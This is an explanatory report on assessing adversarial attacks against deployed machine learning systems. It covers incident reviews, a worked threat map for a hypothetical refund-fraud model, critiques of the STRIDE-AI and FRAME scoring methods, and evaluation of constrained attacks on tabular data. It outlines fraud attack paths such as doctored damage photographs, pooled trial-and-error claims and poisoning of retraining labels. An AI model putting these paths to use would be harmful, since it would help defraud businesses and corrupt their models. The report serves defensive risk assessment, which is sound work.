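These three cases come from a review by Raff and colleagues, who started with the case studies in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. They removed cases if they could find no other detailed account of them, or if people had carried out the attack without algorithmic help, as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist posts. They then added well-known papers that claimed to describe practical attacks, which brought the total to eight.

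Raff and colleagues counted a case as real only if it happened outside academia and involved somebody who meant harm. They checked each case for six problems. The attacker might have had an easier route to the same goal or might not have achieved it, or ordinary safeguards might have been enough to stop the attack. The case might also have been a purely academic experiment, a realistic test by academics who meant no harm, or a third party's disclosure to the affected company.

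| Case | Problems identified by Raff and colleagues | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax invoices | Ordinary safeguards could have prevented most of it | Crime |
| Bing copying Google's search results, 2011 | None | Commercial dispute, in which Microsoft denied Google's account |
| Cylance malware detector | Disclosed by a third party | Demonstration by researchers |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Disclosed by a third party; attacker's goal not met | Demonstration by researchers |
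| A face recognition company's exposed data and code | Disclosed by a third party | Security lapse, with no known attack on the model |
| Copy of a translation model | Academic; no malice; attacker's goal not met | Research experiment |
| Printed pattern on a hat to defeat face recognition | Academic; attacker's goal not met; easier routes exist | Research experiment |
| Sound that defeats voice recognition | Academic; attacker's goal not met; ordinary safeguards would help | Research experiment |

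Of the eight attacks in the review, only the tax fraud was a crime. That proportion can't be applied to attacks in general, because the review deliberately left out those carried out by hand, which make up most of the record in retail and health care. Some of the review's judgements are also debatable. Raff and colleagues see little point in copying a translation model, because a full copy would mean repeating the attack for more than 5,000 pairs of languages, but a company that wanted to translate only between German and English would need just one pair. Their summary also lists the patterned hat under poisoning, although a hat changes only the model's input.

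ATLAS has grown since then, but *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that it still draws on both real cases and tests in which specialists play the attacker. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a case added in December 2025, in which the biometric company iProov used face-swapping tools and virtual camera software to pass a remote identity check under a false name. The method resembles the one used in Shanghai, but iProov's staff tried it in a test environment. iProov also sells identity checks, so it benefits from publicity about weak ones.

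### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Many attacks developed in laboratory research, such as the fast gradient sign method, use gradients, which show an attacker how to change an input to increase the model's error. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for criminal use of these techniques in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found no incident that came from gradients or adversarial examples.

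The researchers then examined data from a security company's phishing detector. NIST's taxonomy describes the same study and reports that it found cropping, masking and blurring. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, roughly twice the number NIST gives. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that have been known for decades.

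Two teams that relied only on their knowledge of phishing also did well in a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector in as few queries as possible. One won with 320 queries, and the other came third with 608. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so counting queries misses part of the effort behind an attack, which is the attacker's time.

Large platforms make gradient attacks even harder. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine models with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block anyone who makes many attempts, and the final decision is not immediate, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected the result.

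The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", is stronger than its evidence. On the last slides of their conference talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." An altered input doesn't show how it was made, so a victim or journalist could rarely tell whether the attacker used gradients. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that simple tricks are common and gradient attacks are rare or unrecognised.

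Later work has added little direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients can make random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat, much like the gradient method it tested. So even if no recorded attack used gradients, criminals may still be able to automate a search for weak points.

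*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared the six most studied attacks with the systems of 271 surveyed practitioners. Every attack was relevant to some systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information that is seldom available in practice.

### Why the record is incomplete

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), about 24 of the practitioners surveyed (17.3%) said they had seen somebody circumvent an AI system. When asked for details, only three described evasion and two described poisoning. Some doubted that what they had seen was intentional, and one described an authorised security test. Many victims may not know what to look for. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews at 28 organisations, where most machine learning engineers and incident responders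 lacked the skills to secure these systems.

Even when an organisation notices an attack, it may record it as something else. Yuan Wei (2021), in Shanghai's *Xinmin Evening News*, describes what appears to be the tax-invoice case. An investigation into invoice fraud uncovered the deception of the face check, and the offenders were punished for infringing citizens' personal information. They had used the same method to help other people get past payment, security and government apps. A search of court records for attacks on AI would probably miss these attacks.

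Other victims know exactly what happened but don't disclose it. A bank that explains how a fraudster got past its model may help the next fraudster and alarm its customers. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) covers only 32 AI security incidents, even though it combines newly collected cases with earlier reports. Published accounts often left out details of the company and its system, which prevented a proper investigation of the attackers' motives.

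*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) lists nine collections of AI incidents, with their sizes as of July 2026. The OECD's incident monitor has more than 16,600 entries and the AI Incident Database more than 1,500, but both include harms that involved no attack, such as unethical uses of AI. ATLAS has 31 case studies. Most of the nine rely on public sources such as news articles rather than reports from victims, so they over-represent newsworthy attacks.

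Cases in these databases also need careful reading. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) labels six of its first eight cases from the AI Incident Database as traditional attacks and two as adversarial. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says attacks on machine learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise. That may well be true, but incident databases can't show how much more frequent the attacks are.

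### What an assessor can still infer

Suppose one attack in 100 becomes public, an invented figure, and that each does so independently of the others. If criminals had used a method 50 times, the chance that none of the attacks became public would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. After 300 uses, it would be about 5%. A lack of recorded attacks is therefore some evidence against widespread use of a method, but almost none against occasional use. The true share that becomes public is probably lower for attacks that victims find hard to recognise.

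The public cases are more informative about methods. Applicants and fraudsters changed inputs they already controlled, and they stopped once something worked. The Shanghai group bypassed the camera, so it didn't need to study the face-matching model. An assessor at a bank can reasonably prioritize these methods over gradient attacks, even without knowing how common either is.

That order may change as defences improve. Raff and colleagues expect banks and governments to face the greatest danger from adversarial attacks, because banks offer large rewards and governments face hostile states with ample resources. They also warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort. A bank that stops fraudsters from replacing the camera's pictures should therefore expect some of them to look for faces, masks or lighting that the matching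 model gets wrong.

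## Mapping the threats to one system and ranking them

Incident records can tell a retailer how other companies lost money, but the retailer still has to work out which methods would succeed against its own system. A threat map sets out who could influence the system, by what means and with what result. An assessor can draw one up in six steps:

1. State the decision the system makes and the worst outcomes of getting it wrong.
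2. List every input to the model and every source of its training data and labels.
3. Name the threat actors, meaning defined kinds of attacker with stated access, knowledge, resources and aims.
4. Mark which features each actor can change, what the change costs and what the actor learns from each attempt.
5. Write out the attack paths, which are the sequences of actions that lead from an actor's starting point to a bad outcome.
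6. Rank the paths, so that testing and spending start with the most serious ones.

Starting with the decision keeps the later steps short. A catalogue of attack techniques lists dozens that could apply to any model, but many of them may cause no harm that matters to this particular operator.

### A refund model with a million claims a year

A hypothetical online retailer, much larger than the gift-card shop, receives 1 million refund claims a year, averaging $40 each and totaling $40 million. A model estimates the probability that each claim is false. If the estimate is below a threshold of 20%, software pays the customer at once and doesn't ask for the item back. Otherwise, an employee examines the claim. The software pays 800,000 claims a year, and staff examine the other 200,000.

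The most obvious bad outcome is paying false claims. If one claim in 100 is false and succeeds, the retailer loses $400,000 a year. A second is refusing honest customers, and Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to ask what would make a model turn away legitimate users. Here, fraudsters could copy the phrases that honest people use to describe broken crockery. If staff catch enough of them, the model may learn in its next round of training to treat those phrases as signs of fraud, whoever uses them. A third bad outcome is receiving so many doubtful claims that staff have too little time to examine any of them properly.

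The model's inputs come from the customer's claim form, the account's history and the delivery company's records. Its training data are the past two years of claims. Some of the labels come from staff decisions and from inspections of the few items that customers send back. The retailer labels all other paid claims as honest because nobody has complained about them.

That last rule is the weakest part of the design. Up to 800,000 labels a year are assigned without any check, and every false claim that succeeds is recorded as an example of an honest one. Marshall and colleagues also ask how an operator would know if its system's outputs were wrong but caused no reported errors, and this retailer wouldn't know for most of its claims.

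### What each actor can change

The first actor is a customer who wants one refund. They have their own account, no technical skill and no knowledge of the model beyond the outcomes of their earlier claims. The second is an organised group that runs several hundred accounts, resells the goods and shares its results. The third is an employee in the refunds department who can see scores and alter records, and who wants a share of the money from accomplices' claims.

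| Feature or label | Customer | Organised group | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason and written explanation | Free | Free, with wording already tried on other accounts | Can edit, but the system logs the edit |
| Photograph of the damage | A few minutes with an image editor | The same, in bulk | Can attach another picture, with a log entry |
| Value of the item | Must buy something else | Must buy something else, but recovers most of the price by resale | No control |
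| Age of the account | Must wait | About $20 for an old account | No control |
| Share of past orders refunded | Must make more honest purchases | Spreads its claims over many accounts | Can reclassify old claims |
| Delivery company's record | No control | Needs help from a driver | No control |
| Label used in retraining | "Honest" if the claim succeeds | "Honest" for every claim that succeeds | Can enter a false inspection result |
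| Feedback from an attempt | Paid or held, within minutes | The same, pooled from hundreds of claims | The score, the threshold and the main reasons |

The group cannot backdate an account but can buy an old one, so it would be a mistake to enter "no control" for the group under account age in this table. The assessor should ask how someone could obtain the desired value by any means, including paying for it. The delivery company's record is the hardest feature for all three actors to change. If the model relies on it heavily, false claims will be harder to get through, much as the buyer's limited control protected the payment model that Zeng and colleagues tested.

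The actors can also work together. An employee who tells the group the threshold and the main reasons for each score saves it hundreds of test claims and gives it gray-box knowledge. The assessor should treat that partnership as a fourth actor, because neither one's column covers what the two can do together.

This layout resembles Trike, an older method. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a threat-modelling method for organisations that rely on cloud services, describes Trike as a matrix of actors, assets and actions combined with a stated level of acceptable risk. The refund table adds what each change costs the actor, which largely determines whether they try it, and what feedback they get, which largely determines how quickly they improve.

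### From features to attack paths

An attack path should be specific enough for a colleague to check each step. Four paths follow from the table:

- **False photograph.** A customer buys a $40 item, edits a picture of it to show a crack and selects "arrived damaged". The model's estimate falls below 20%, and the customer keeps both the money and the item.
- **Pooled trial and error.** The group buys old accounts and makes cheap claims with different goods, reasons and wording. It repeats the combinations that succeed on items worth about $120, then resells them.
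- **Distorted retraining.** The group's successful claims enter the training data as honest ones. The retrained model gives similar claims lower scores, so more false claims from ordinary customers also succeed.
- **False approval.** An accomplice claims for an item worth $200, which goes to staff. The employee approves it and records an inspection that never took place.

The photograph path and the group's path both depend on the retailer not asking for the item back. Shared steps like this are harder to spot by eye in a system with many components. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real-world, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2023) extends MulVAL, a program that generates graphs of attack paths through a computer network, to include attacks on machine learning components. This should help most where an attacker has to break into several machines before reaching the model, and less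 here, where a customer with an image editor needs only the claim form.

### Ranking the paths by expected loss

The simplest useful ranking multiplies three estimates:

expected yearly loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

The figures in the next table are invented. As in the refund example, the retailer doesn't get the item back, so it loses the whole refund.

| Attack path | Attempts a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
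|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled trial and error | 4,000 | 75% | $120 | $360,000 |
| False photograph | 10,000 | 50% | $40 | $200,000 |
| False approval | 300 | 95% | $200 | $57,000 |
| Distorted retraining | Adds none | Raises the false-photograph rate to 60% | $40 | $40,000 extra |

Before trusting the top line of the ranking, the assessor should check that the group would make money, as with the customer who resold a lamp after a false claim. If the group resells a $120 item for $108 and uses each $20 account for ten claims, each claim costs it $14 ($12 lost on the resale and $2 for the account). It breaks even when about 12% of its claims succeed, so even a much better model might not deter it.

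The order of the first two paths depends mostly on the group's success rate, which nobody has measured. The group causes the larger loss only if that rate is above about 42%, because 4,000 × 0.42 × $120 is roughly the $200,000 lost to false photographs. Measuring the rate would do more to settle the ranking than refining the estimate for the employee, whose path stays in third place under any plausible success rate.

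Ranges express this uncertainty better than single figures. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the resulting loss, producing a distribution of possible losses. If the retailer considers any success rate between 20% and 90% equally likely for the group and keeps its other estimates fixed, the group's path ranks first in about 69% of the draws. This supports investigating that path first, but it doesn't justify ignoring the photographs.

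Different people should supply the estimates. In *SecMLOps* (2026), which applies a similar analysis to a pedestrian-detection system, a security engineer judged how likely each threat was, an architect judged its effect on the system, and the engineer who runs the model judged the operational consequences. At the retailer, fraud investigators probably know most about how often attacks are attempted, and data scientists can test how often they succeed.

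The assessor should also grade the evidence behind each estimate. The photograph path is well supported, because police recorded a false refund claim that used synthetic video in the crab case. Distorted retraining of a refund model is only a plausible extension of attacks on other systems. The assessor should list harm to honest customers separately, because if a customer is wrongly refused a $40 refund, a ranking by the retailer's dollar losses would count the customer's loss as a saving.

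### Finding missed threats with STRIDE-AI

A map built around actors and features can overlook parts of the system that no customer touches. STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised for conventional software, starts from types of threat instead. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one shouldn't have).

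Mauri and Damiani adapted the checklist to machine learning in *STRIDE-AI* (2021). The assessor states the security properties the system should have, surveys its assets, such as raw data, labels, test cases and the model's outputs, and selects the relevant ones. The assessor then identifies threats to each asset and looks for weaknesses that would make those threats real. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's *STRIDE-AI* (2026) presents a separate method for generative systems.

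*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) borrows an engineering procedure called failure mode and effects analysis. The owner of an asset lists what the asset is supposed to do, managers describe how it could fail, and security analysts match each failure to a threat. Prompts for this exercise include what the asset must not do, what has gone wrong with it before and how somebody could misuse it.

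Their worked example is a model that predicts equipment failures for a renewable energy company. A data logger signs the readings it receives from sensors at power stations. The company later labels the data and sends it to a separate platform for training. The analysts asked how someone could tamper with this training data and drew the answers as a tree. They could delete the branch in which an attacker adds false readings, because those would lack a valid signature, but they had to keep the one in which an attacker changes the labels, because the signature doesn't cover anything added afterwards. A signed photograph would leave the same gap at the refund retailer, where staff add the label later.

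Using STRIDE-AI, the retailer would also identify two assets missing from the feature table, validation data and held-out test cases. Validation data help determine when training stops, and Mauri and Damiani report that corrupting a small fraction of them can end training too early. Held-out test cases are used to check the deployed model on especially important inputs. An employee who removed the most convincing false claims from these cases could make a weak model look sound.

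The method is less suited to the retailer's main problem. Mauri and Damiani define integrity as protection against changes by unauthorised third parties, and authorisation as allowing only authorised parties to submit inputs. A customer who sends a false photograph is authorised to submit it and has changed nothing that belongs to the retailer. An assessor who applied the definitions strictly could miss this case, although Mauri and Damiani do list attackers who modify raw data to get a desired answer. *TRACE* criticises STRIDE more broadly for having categories that don't cover who the actor is or whether the action was authorised. It adds that detailed system diagrams can produce an unmanageable number of threats.

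STRIDE doesn't rank threats either. Microsoft's companion system, DREAD, scores a threat for its damage, reproducibility, exploitability, number of affected users and discoverability. In the energy example, the five scores for spoofing were 5, 2, 4, 2 and 7, an average of 4.0. Those for tampering were 7, 2, 6, 2 and 5, an average of 4.4. If a second assessor had given tampering 5 for damage instead of 7, the two threats would have tied. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that DREAD is subjective and use it only for a quick preliminary assessment. Marshall and colleagues avoid such scoring by fixing a severity for most types of attack, such as "critical" for targeted misclassification. But a fixed label can't distinguish the group's $360,000 from the customers' $200,000.

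For the refund model, it would make sense to rank the threats with the actor and feature table and check for missing assets with STRIDE-AI.

### How FRAME calculates a score

FRAME, the method that Shapira and colleagues tried on a review-scoring model, is meant to make the ranking more systematic. The person who runs the system answers 33 questions, and software compares the answers with a list of nearly 80 attacks. Eleven questions are about how serious various harms would be, 18 are about conditions that help or hinder an attacker, and four are about the model and its data. A language model rewrites the questions to suit the system, so the person answering doesn't need to know the research vocabulary.

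Each questionnaire covers one threat actor, so the refund retailer would need at least three. The answers about harm and attack conditions become numbers between 0 and 1. FRAME then calculates each attack's score in five stages.

**Feasibility.** FRAME multiplies the values for all the conditions an attack depends on. Trial and error with only the final decision as feedback depends on four: how far developers have engineered the features by hand, how well the system checks incoming data, how much feedback it gives and how easily the actor can submit an input. If these are worth 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the organised group, the feasibility is

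*F* = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.125

**Normalisation.** The software takes the logarithm of each feasibility and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1:

*N* = (log(*F* + ε) − min) ÷ (max − min)

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the formula from taking the logarithm of zero, and min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms on the list. FRAME calculates *N* separately for digital attacks, such as uploading an edited picture, and physical ones, such as placing an object in front of a camera.

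**Success rate.** Shapira and colleagues used a language model to collect success rates from published attacks. If any match both the technique and the system exactly, FRAME uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the criteria in steps and takes a weighted average that favours closer matches. For example, using invented weights, if close matches averaged 60% with a weight of 3 and looser matches averaged 90% with a weight of 1, the estimate would be (3 × 60 + 90) ÷ 4 = 67.5%.

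**Likelihood.** For each mode, the likelihood *L* is *N* multiplied by the success rate. FRAME combines the two modes as

*L* = 1 − (1 − *L*digital) × (1 − *L*physical)

**Impact and final score.** FRAME multiplies the likelihood by an impact figure *I* and by 10, and caps the result at 10.

FRAME gives some attacks a score of zero regardless of its formula. It rules out white-box attacks unless the actor knows the model completely or can see its full workings, and it rules out attacks that need the model's numerical scores if the system reveals only decisions. For the refund model, this would remove many attacks from the customer's list but leave some on the employee's, since the employee can see those scores. These rules are probably the most useful part of FRAME for someone working by hand, because each removal has a stated reason that a colleague can check.

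### Results for six systems

Shapira and colleagues applied FRAME to six systems that different organisations had deployed. The people who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire.

| System | Threat actor | Highest-ranked attack | Score | Experts' accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of product reviews | Someone posing as a buyer | Input manipulation by trial and error | 5.984 | 9/10 |
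| Detection of malicious email | An outside sender | Input manipulation by trial and error | 7.48 | 9/10 |
| Traffic control in a mobile network | Malicious phones or other devices | Backdoor through clean-label poisoning | 7.0 | 10/10 |
| Ranking of product pictures | A seller | Input manipulation by trial and error | 7.48 | 8/10 |
| Control of satellite beams | Infected devices | Input manipulation by trial and error | 7.389 | 10/10 |
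| Relevance of products in search | A seller | Input manipulation by trial and error | 5.984 | 8/10 |

The review model decides which reviews shoppers see first. In the top-ranked attack, someone posts different versions of a review and watches where each appears. In the second, which scored 5.593, an attacker trains a substitute model on public reviews and uses it to write reviews that should rank highly. Two attacks that slow the system down scored 2.849 and 2.737, and copying the model scored 2.682. A chart in the paper pairs these scores with the wrong attacks, but the detailed descriptions and the later retraining example agree.

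The system's owners accepted this order. They feared manipulated rankings most and expected users or administrators to notice a slowdown quickly. The order is plausible and fits the wider record of people who manipulate inputs they already control. However, none of the top five attacks involves voting on other people's reviews, which the FTC accused Sunday Riley's staff of doing on Sephora's website. FRAME's actor was someone who submits reviews, so an assessor who wanted to include voting attacks would have to describe an actor who votes.

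The ratings are weaker support for FRAME than they look. The people who had filled in the questionnaire said whether they agreed with the top-ranked attacks. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning then reviewed the results together and rated their accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. People may find it easier to agree with a plausible ranking they have just read than to come up with a different one. A stronger test would have been to have each specialist rank the attacks separately before seeing FRAME's ranking.

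The published evaluation would also have benefited from a simple baseline. Someone who always ranked trial and error first would have matched FRAME's top choice on five of the six systems without asking any questions. FRAME may do better further down the list, but the evaluation doesn't test that.

### Problems in the formulas

The printed formula for impact contradicts the explanation beside it. Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the number and severity of the harms, but their equation is

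*I* = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × …

where each *s* is the severity of one harm. For an attack with a single harm of severity 0.8, this gives 0.2. If the severity falls to 0.2, the impact rises to 0.8. Suppose the group's trial-and-error attack on the refund model has a likelihood of 0.6. It would score 1.2 if the harm were severe and 4.8 if it were slight.

The likely correction is to subtract the product from 1:

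*I* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × …

This version matches the explanation and gives the severe attack a score of 4.8. The published results suggest that the software used something like it. Trial and error scored 7.48 on two systems and 5.984 on two others, and 5.984 is 0.8 × 7.48. The simplest explanation is that the first two owners rated the harm at 1 and the other two at 0.8. Under the printed equation, a severity of 1 would have produced a score of zero. This is an inference from the numbers, so anyone reusing FRAME should check the calculation in the software.

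If that explanation is right, it also suggests that FRAME used the same success rate for emails, pictures, reviews and product descriptions, although its rates are supposed to depend on the kind of system. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in its collection and cybersecurity for 21%, so FRAME may often have to rely on loose matches for systems in other fields. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of the automatically extracted records by hand and gave them an average accuracy of 0.8. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work, so the collected rates are probably higher than an ordinary criminal would achieve.

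Normalisation causes a different problem, because each score depends on which other attacks are on the list. Suppose the feasibilities for the refund model range from 0.001 to 0.125, and one attack has a feasibility of 0.015. Ignoring ε, its normalised value is 0.56. If somebody adds an almost impossible attack with a feasibility of 0.00001, that value rises to 0.78 and the original attack's final score rises by 38%, although nothing about the retailer or the attacker has changed.

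The most feasible attack always gets 1, even on a very well protected system. A score of 6 for one model and 4 for another therefore doesn't show that the first is in greater danger. The formula also divides zero by zero when every attack has the same feasibility. This happens to the physical scores if physical manipulation is impossible, so the software needs a separate rule for that case. An assessor could avoid both problems by using fixed limits for every system, or by leaving feasibility unnormalised.

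Multiplying the scores also lowers an attack's feasibility as more conditions are listed. Three conditions scored at 0.5 each give a feasibility of 0.125, but five give 0.031. An attack can therefore rank lower just because whoever wrote the list split its requirements more finely. FRAME also has no question about the attacker's profit. The specialists suggested adding a question about the number of queries an attack needs, since monitoring may detect a large number. For refunds, that number also determines the cost, because every attempt requires a purchase.

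### Updating a score after retraining

Shapira and colleagues also show how to lower a score after an operator adopts adversarial retraining, which means training the model on manipulated examples labelled with the right answers. They multiply the old score by the success rate that published attacks achieved against retrained models. An attack with a score of 6.0 and a new success rate of 30% gets

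6.0 × 0.3 = 1.8

The old score already contained a success rate, however, so this calculation counts success twice. If the original rate was 80%, the assessor should replace it:

6.0 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 2.25

The mistake is clearest when a defence does nothing. The success rate would stay at 80%, but the published method would still reduce the score from 6.0 to 4.8.

The error can change the ranking. On the review model, the method reduced the scores of the two input-manipulation attacks from 5.984 and 5.593 to 1.795 and 1.678, which put them below the slowdown and copying attacks. If both attacks had originally succeeded 80% of the time, the corrected scores would be 2.24 and 2.10, still below the other three. If the original rate was 50%, the corrected scores would be 3.59 and 3.36, and both attacks would return to the top. In that case, an operator who relied on the published figures could turn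 its attention away from manipulated reviews while they were still its most serious threat.

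## Testing a model and the decision process around it

A threat ranking is based on estimates, and testing can replace the most uncertain of them with measurements. For the refund retailer, the most useful measurement would be the organised group's success rate, because the group is the costliest threat only if that rate exceeds about 42%. The assessor therefore needs a test in which someone acts as the group would, with the same access and limits.

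### Writing the test plan

The result of a test depends heavily on what the tester may do, so the assessor should fix this before the first attempt. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can alter the training data, its labels, the model, its source code or the inputs it receives, and by whether they can send it queries. The group can alter inputs and learn from each decision. It can also influence retraining, but that takes months to show and needs a separate test. A plan for the group might look like this:

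| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Actor | Organised group with ordinary customer accounts |
| Knowledge | Only the decision on each claim, never the score or threshold |
| Permitted changes | Goods, stated reason, wording, photographs and choice of account, but not delivery records |
| Tries | 300 claims from 60 accounts over four weeks |
| Success | The retailer pays a false claim and doesn't recover the money within 30 days |
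| Comparison | 100 false claims with no attempt at disguise, and 100 honest claims |
| Limits | Written approval, a spending cap, and a named person who can stop the test |

A retailer testing its fraud model should count only the false claims it pays as successful attacks, because a fraudster gains nothing when a claim moves from "pay" to "hold". Researchers often count every prediction that changes, in either direction, as Zeng and colleagues do in their benchmark of fraud and credit models.

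The comparison claims show how much the disguise adds. If the retailer pays 50% of the undisguised false claims and 55% of the disguised ones, it has a general problem with false claims, and the disguise makes little difference. For numerical data, the tester can compare the attack with random changes of the same size. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) recommends separating the effect of an optimised attack from a model's sensitivity to ordinary noise.

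Written approval protects the testers legally, but the retailer also has to protect its own data. Someone outside the refunds department should keep a sealed list of the test claims so that the retailer can recover the payments and remove the claims from its training data. Otherwise the successful test claims would enter the next round of training as honest claims and poison the model.

### The model alone and the whole process

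Testing can begin on a copy of the model on a separate computer, where thousands of attempts take little effort and affect no customers. This is the quickest way to find out which changes affect the score. However, the copy leaves out the rules, account limits and staff that also determine whether a claim succeeds.

Suppose the model clears 60 of 100 disguised false claims for automatic payment. A rule against reused photographs stops 15 of those 60, and staff mistakenly approve four of the 40 claims that the model held. In total, 49 false claims are paid rather than 60, so testing the model alone overstated the danger.

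It could also understate the danger. Suppose a stricter model clears only 20 of the claims, and the photograph rule stops five of those. Staff then have 80 claims to examine instead of 40. If they rush and approve half of them, 55 false claims succeed in total, six more than with the weaker model. The tester should therefore record which stage stopped each attempt.

Staff should not know which claims are tests or when testing takes place. In the lung-scan experiment, radiologists who knew about the attack began to mistake genuine scans for fakes. Refund staff who are on alert might similarly refuse more claims of every kind. A manager can tell staff that tests will happen during the year, without giving dates.

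### What white-box, transfer and query-based tests can show

The tester can compute an attack from the model's own parameters, prepare it on a substitute model and transfer it to the real one, or improve it by querying the real model, and each method tests something different.

| Method | What a success shows | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weakness exists, and someone with full knowledge could find it | A better method might succeed |
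| Transfer | An outsider could prepare the attack without the operator seeing | The substitute may have been a poor copy |
| Query-based | An outsider could find the weakness within the stated number of tries | More tries or better choices might succeed |

White-box tests can mislead when applied to fraud models, because many of these consist of decision trees, which lack the gradients that the usual attacks need. A gradient attack leaves such a model's accuracy unchanged, which can be mistaken for resistance. Zeng and colleagues do not count these results as tests and rely on query-based attacks for their tree models.

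Query-based tests come closest to what most outsiders can do, provided the tester gets the same feedback they do. A method that relies on exact scores is unrealistic if customers see only "paid" or "held". The method also has to work within the number of tries the test plan allows.

Testing a model with a single attack is not enough, as an experiment on network security shows. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a tree-based model that sorts network traffic into four classes. They ran four attacks on the same 1,000 records, of which the model had classified 99.3% correctly. All four attacks had to produce records with valid categories, and none needed access to the model's internals.

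| Attack | Predictions changed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 89.2% | 0.17 seconds |
| HopSkipJump | 42.9% | 196 seconds |
| Boundary Attack | 9.4% | 422 seconds |
| Zeroth Order Optimization | 0% | 2 seconds |

An assessor who ran only the last attack would have reported a perfectly robust model. The most successful attack was also the fastest, so a long computation does not guarantee a thorough test. A2PM had an advantage, though, because it uses information about the data's distribution that an outsider might not have.

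### Realistic changes to tabular data

A test on tabular data can also fail if it allows changes that nobody could make. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish rules about which fields can change, which values each field can take, and how fields depend on one another. Only 13 of the 53 studies they reviewed dealt with all three.

Loans provide a clear example of dependent fields. The monthly payment on a loan of amount *L*, at monthly interest rate *r* for *t* months, is

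payment = *L* × *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ ÷ [(1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1]

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly payment of $332.14. If an applicant lowers the amount to $9,000, the payment has to fall to $298.93. A record that still lists $332.14 fails a simple consistency check before it reaches the model.

Testers often let an attack change anything and delete the invalid records afterwards. Zeng and colleagues compared this shortcut with attacks restricted to valid records from the start. They used a public dataset of 1.3 million loans and tested a neural network on a sample of about 26,800. All the attacks were white-box and had the same limit on the size of changes. The counts are averages over three runs.

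| How the test handled the rules | Valid records whose prediction changed | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 0.308 |
| Invalid records deleted afterwards | 3.7 | 0.306 |
| Payment formula enforced at every step | 2,071.0 | 0.105 |
| Formula enforced, and only borrower-controlled fields changed | 2,832.3 | 0.105 |

Random ranking would give a PR-AUC of about 0.2 here, because about a fifth of the loans were bad. An assessor who deleted the invalid records would conclude that the attack had almost no effect. An attacker who followed the formula pushed the model's PR-AUC below that of random ranking. The first attack produced few valid records because it wasn't designed to produce them, so its failure is weak evidence about the model.

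Restricting the attacker to fields that borrowers control increased the number of successful attacks. Both versions that enforced the formula changed about 2,830 predictions, but about 27% of those records broke some other rule without the restriction, and none did with it. A similar restriction nearly stopped the attack on online payments in the same benchmark, because buyers controlled few of the fields that mattered. The effect therefore has to be measured for each system.

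The choice of method can also change which model looks safest. On the payment data, Zeng and colleagues attacked three types of model with queries. XGBoost, a tree-based model, ranked last when they counted all the altered records and first when they deleted the invalid ones. They didn't test the tree models, which many fraud departments use, against an attack that obeys the rules from the start, so their benchmark doesn't show how those models would rank under such an attack.

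A similar problem affects the scores that Silva and colleagues calculated. HopSkipJump changed 42.9% of predictions with constraints and 81.8% without them, but the unconstrained attack put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. The researchers' testing tool, AURORA, gives unrealistic records much less weight, which reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%. It then calculates a robustness score by subtracting the average of three measures of damage from 100.

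| Attacks in the test | Average over all attacks | Most damaging attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Without constraints | 83 ("very robust") | 73 ("robust") |
| With constraints | 65 ("robust") | 13 ("not robust") |

The model was the same throughout. Silva and colleagues warn that a user can misjudge a model by testing it with unsuitable attacks, as the scores in the first row show. The average of 65 is also inflated by the attack that changed nothing. Leaving that attack out would lower the average to about 54, by a rough calculation from the published results. Since a real attacker can choose the method that works best, the score of 13 is more useful.

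Even the constrained attacks may have had too few restrictions. They kept one valid category per field, but they could change a connection's protocol without checking that the traffic would still work. Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between fields to future work.

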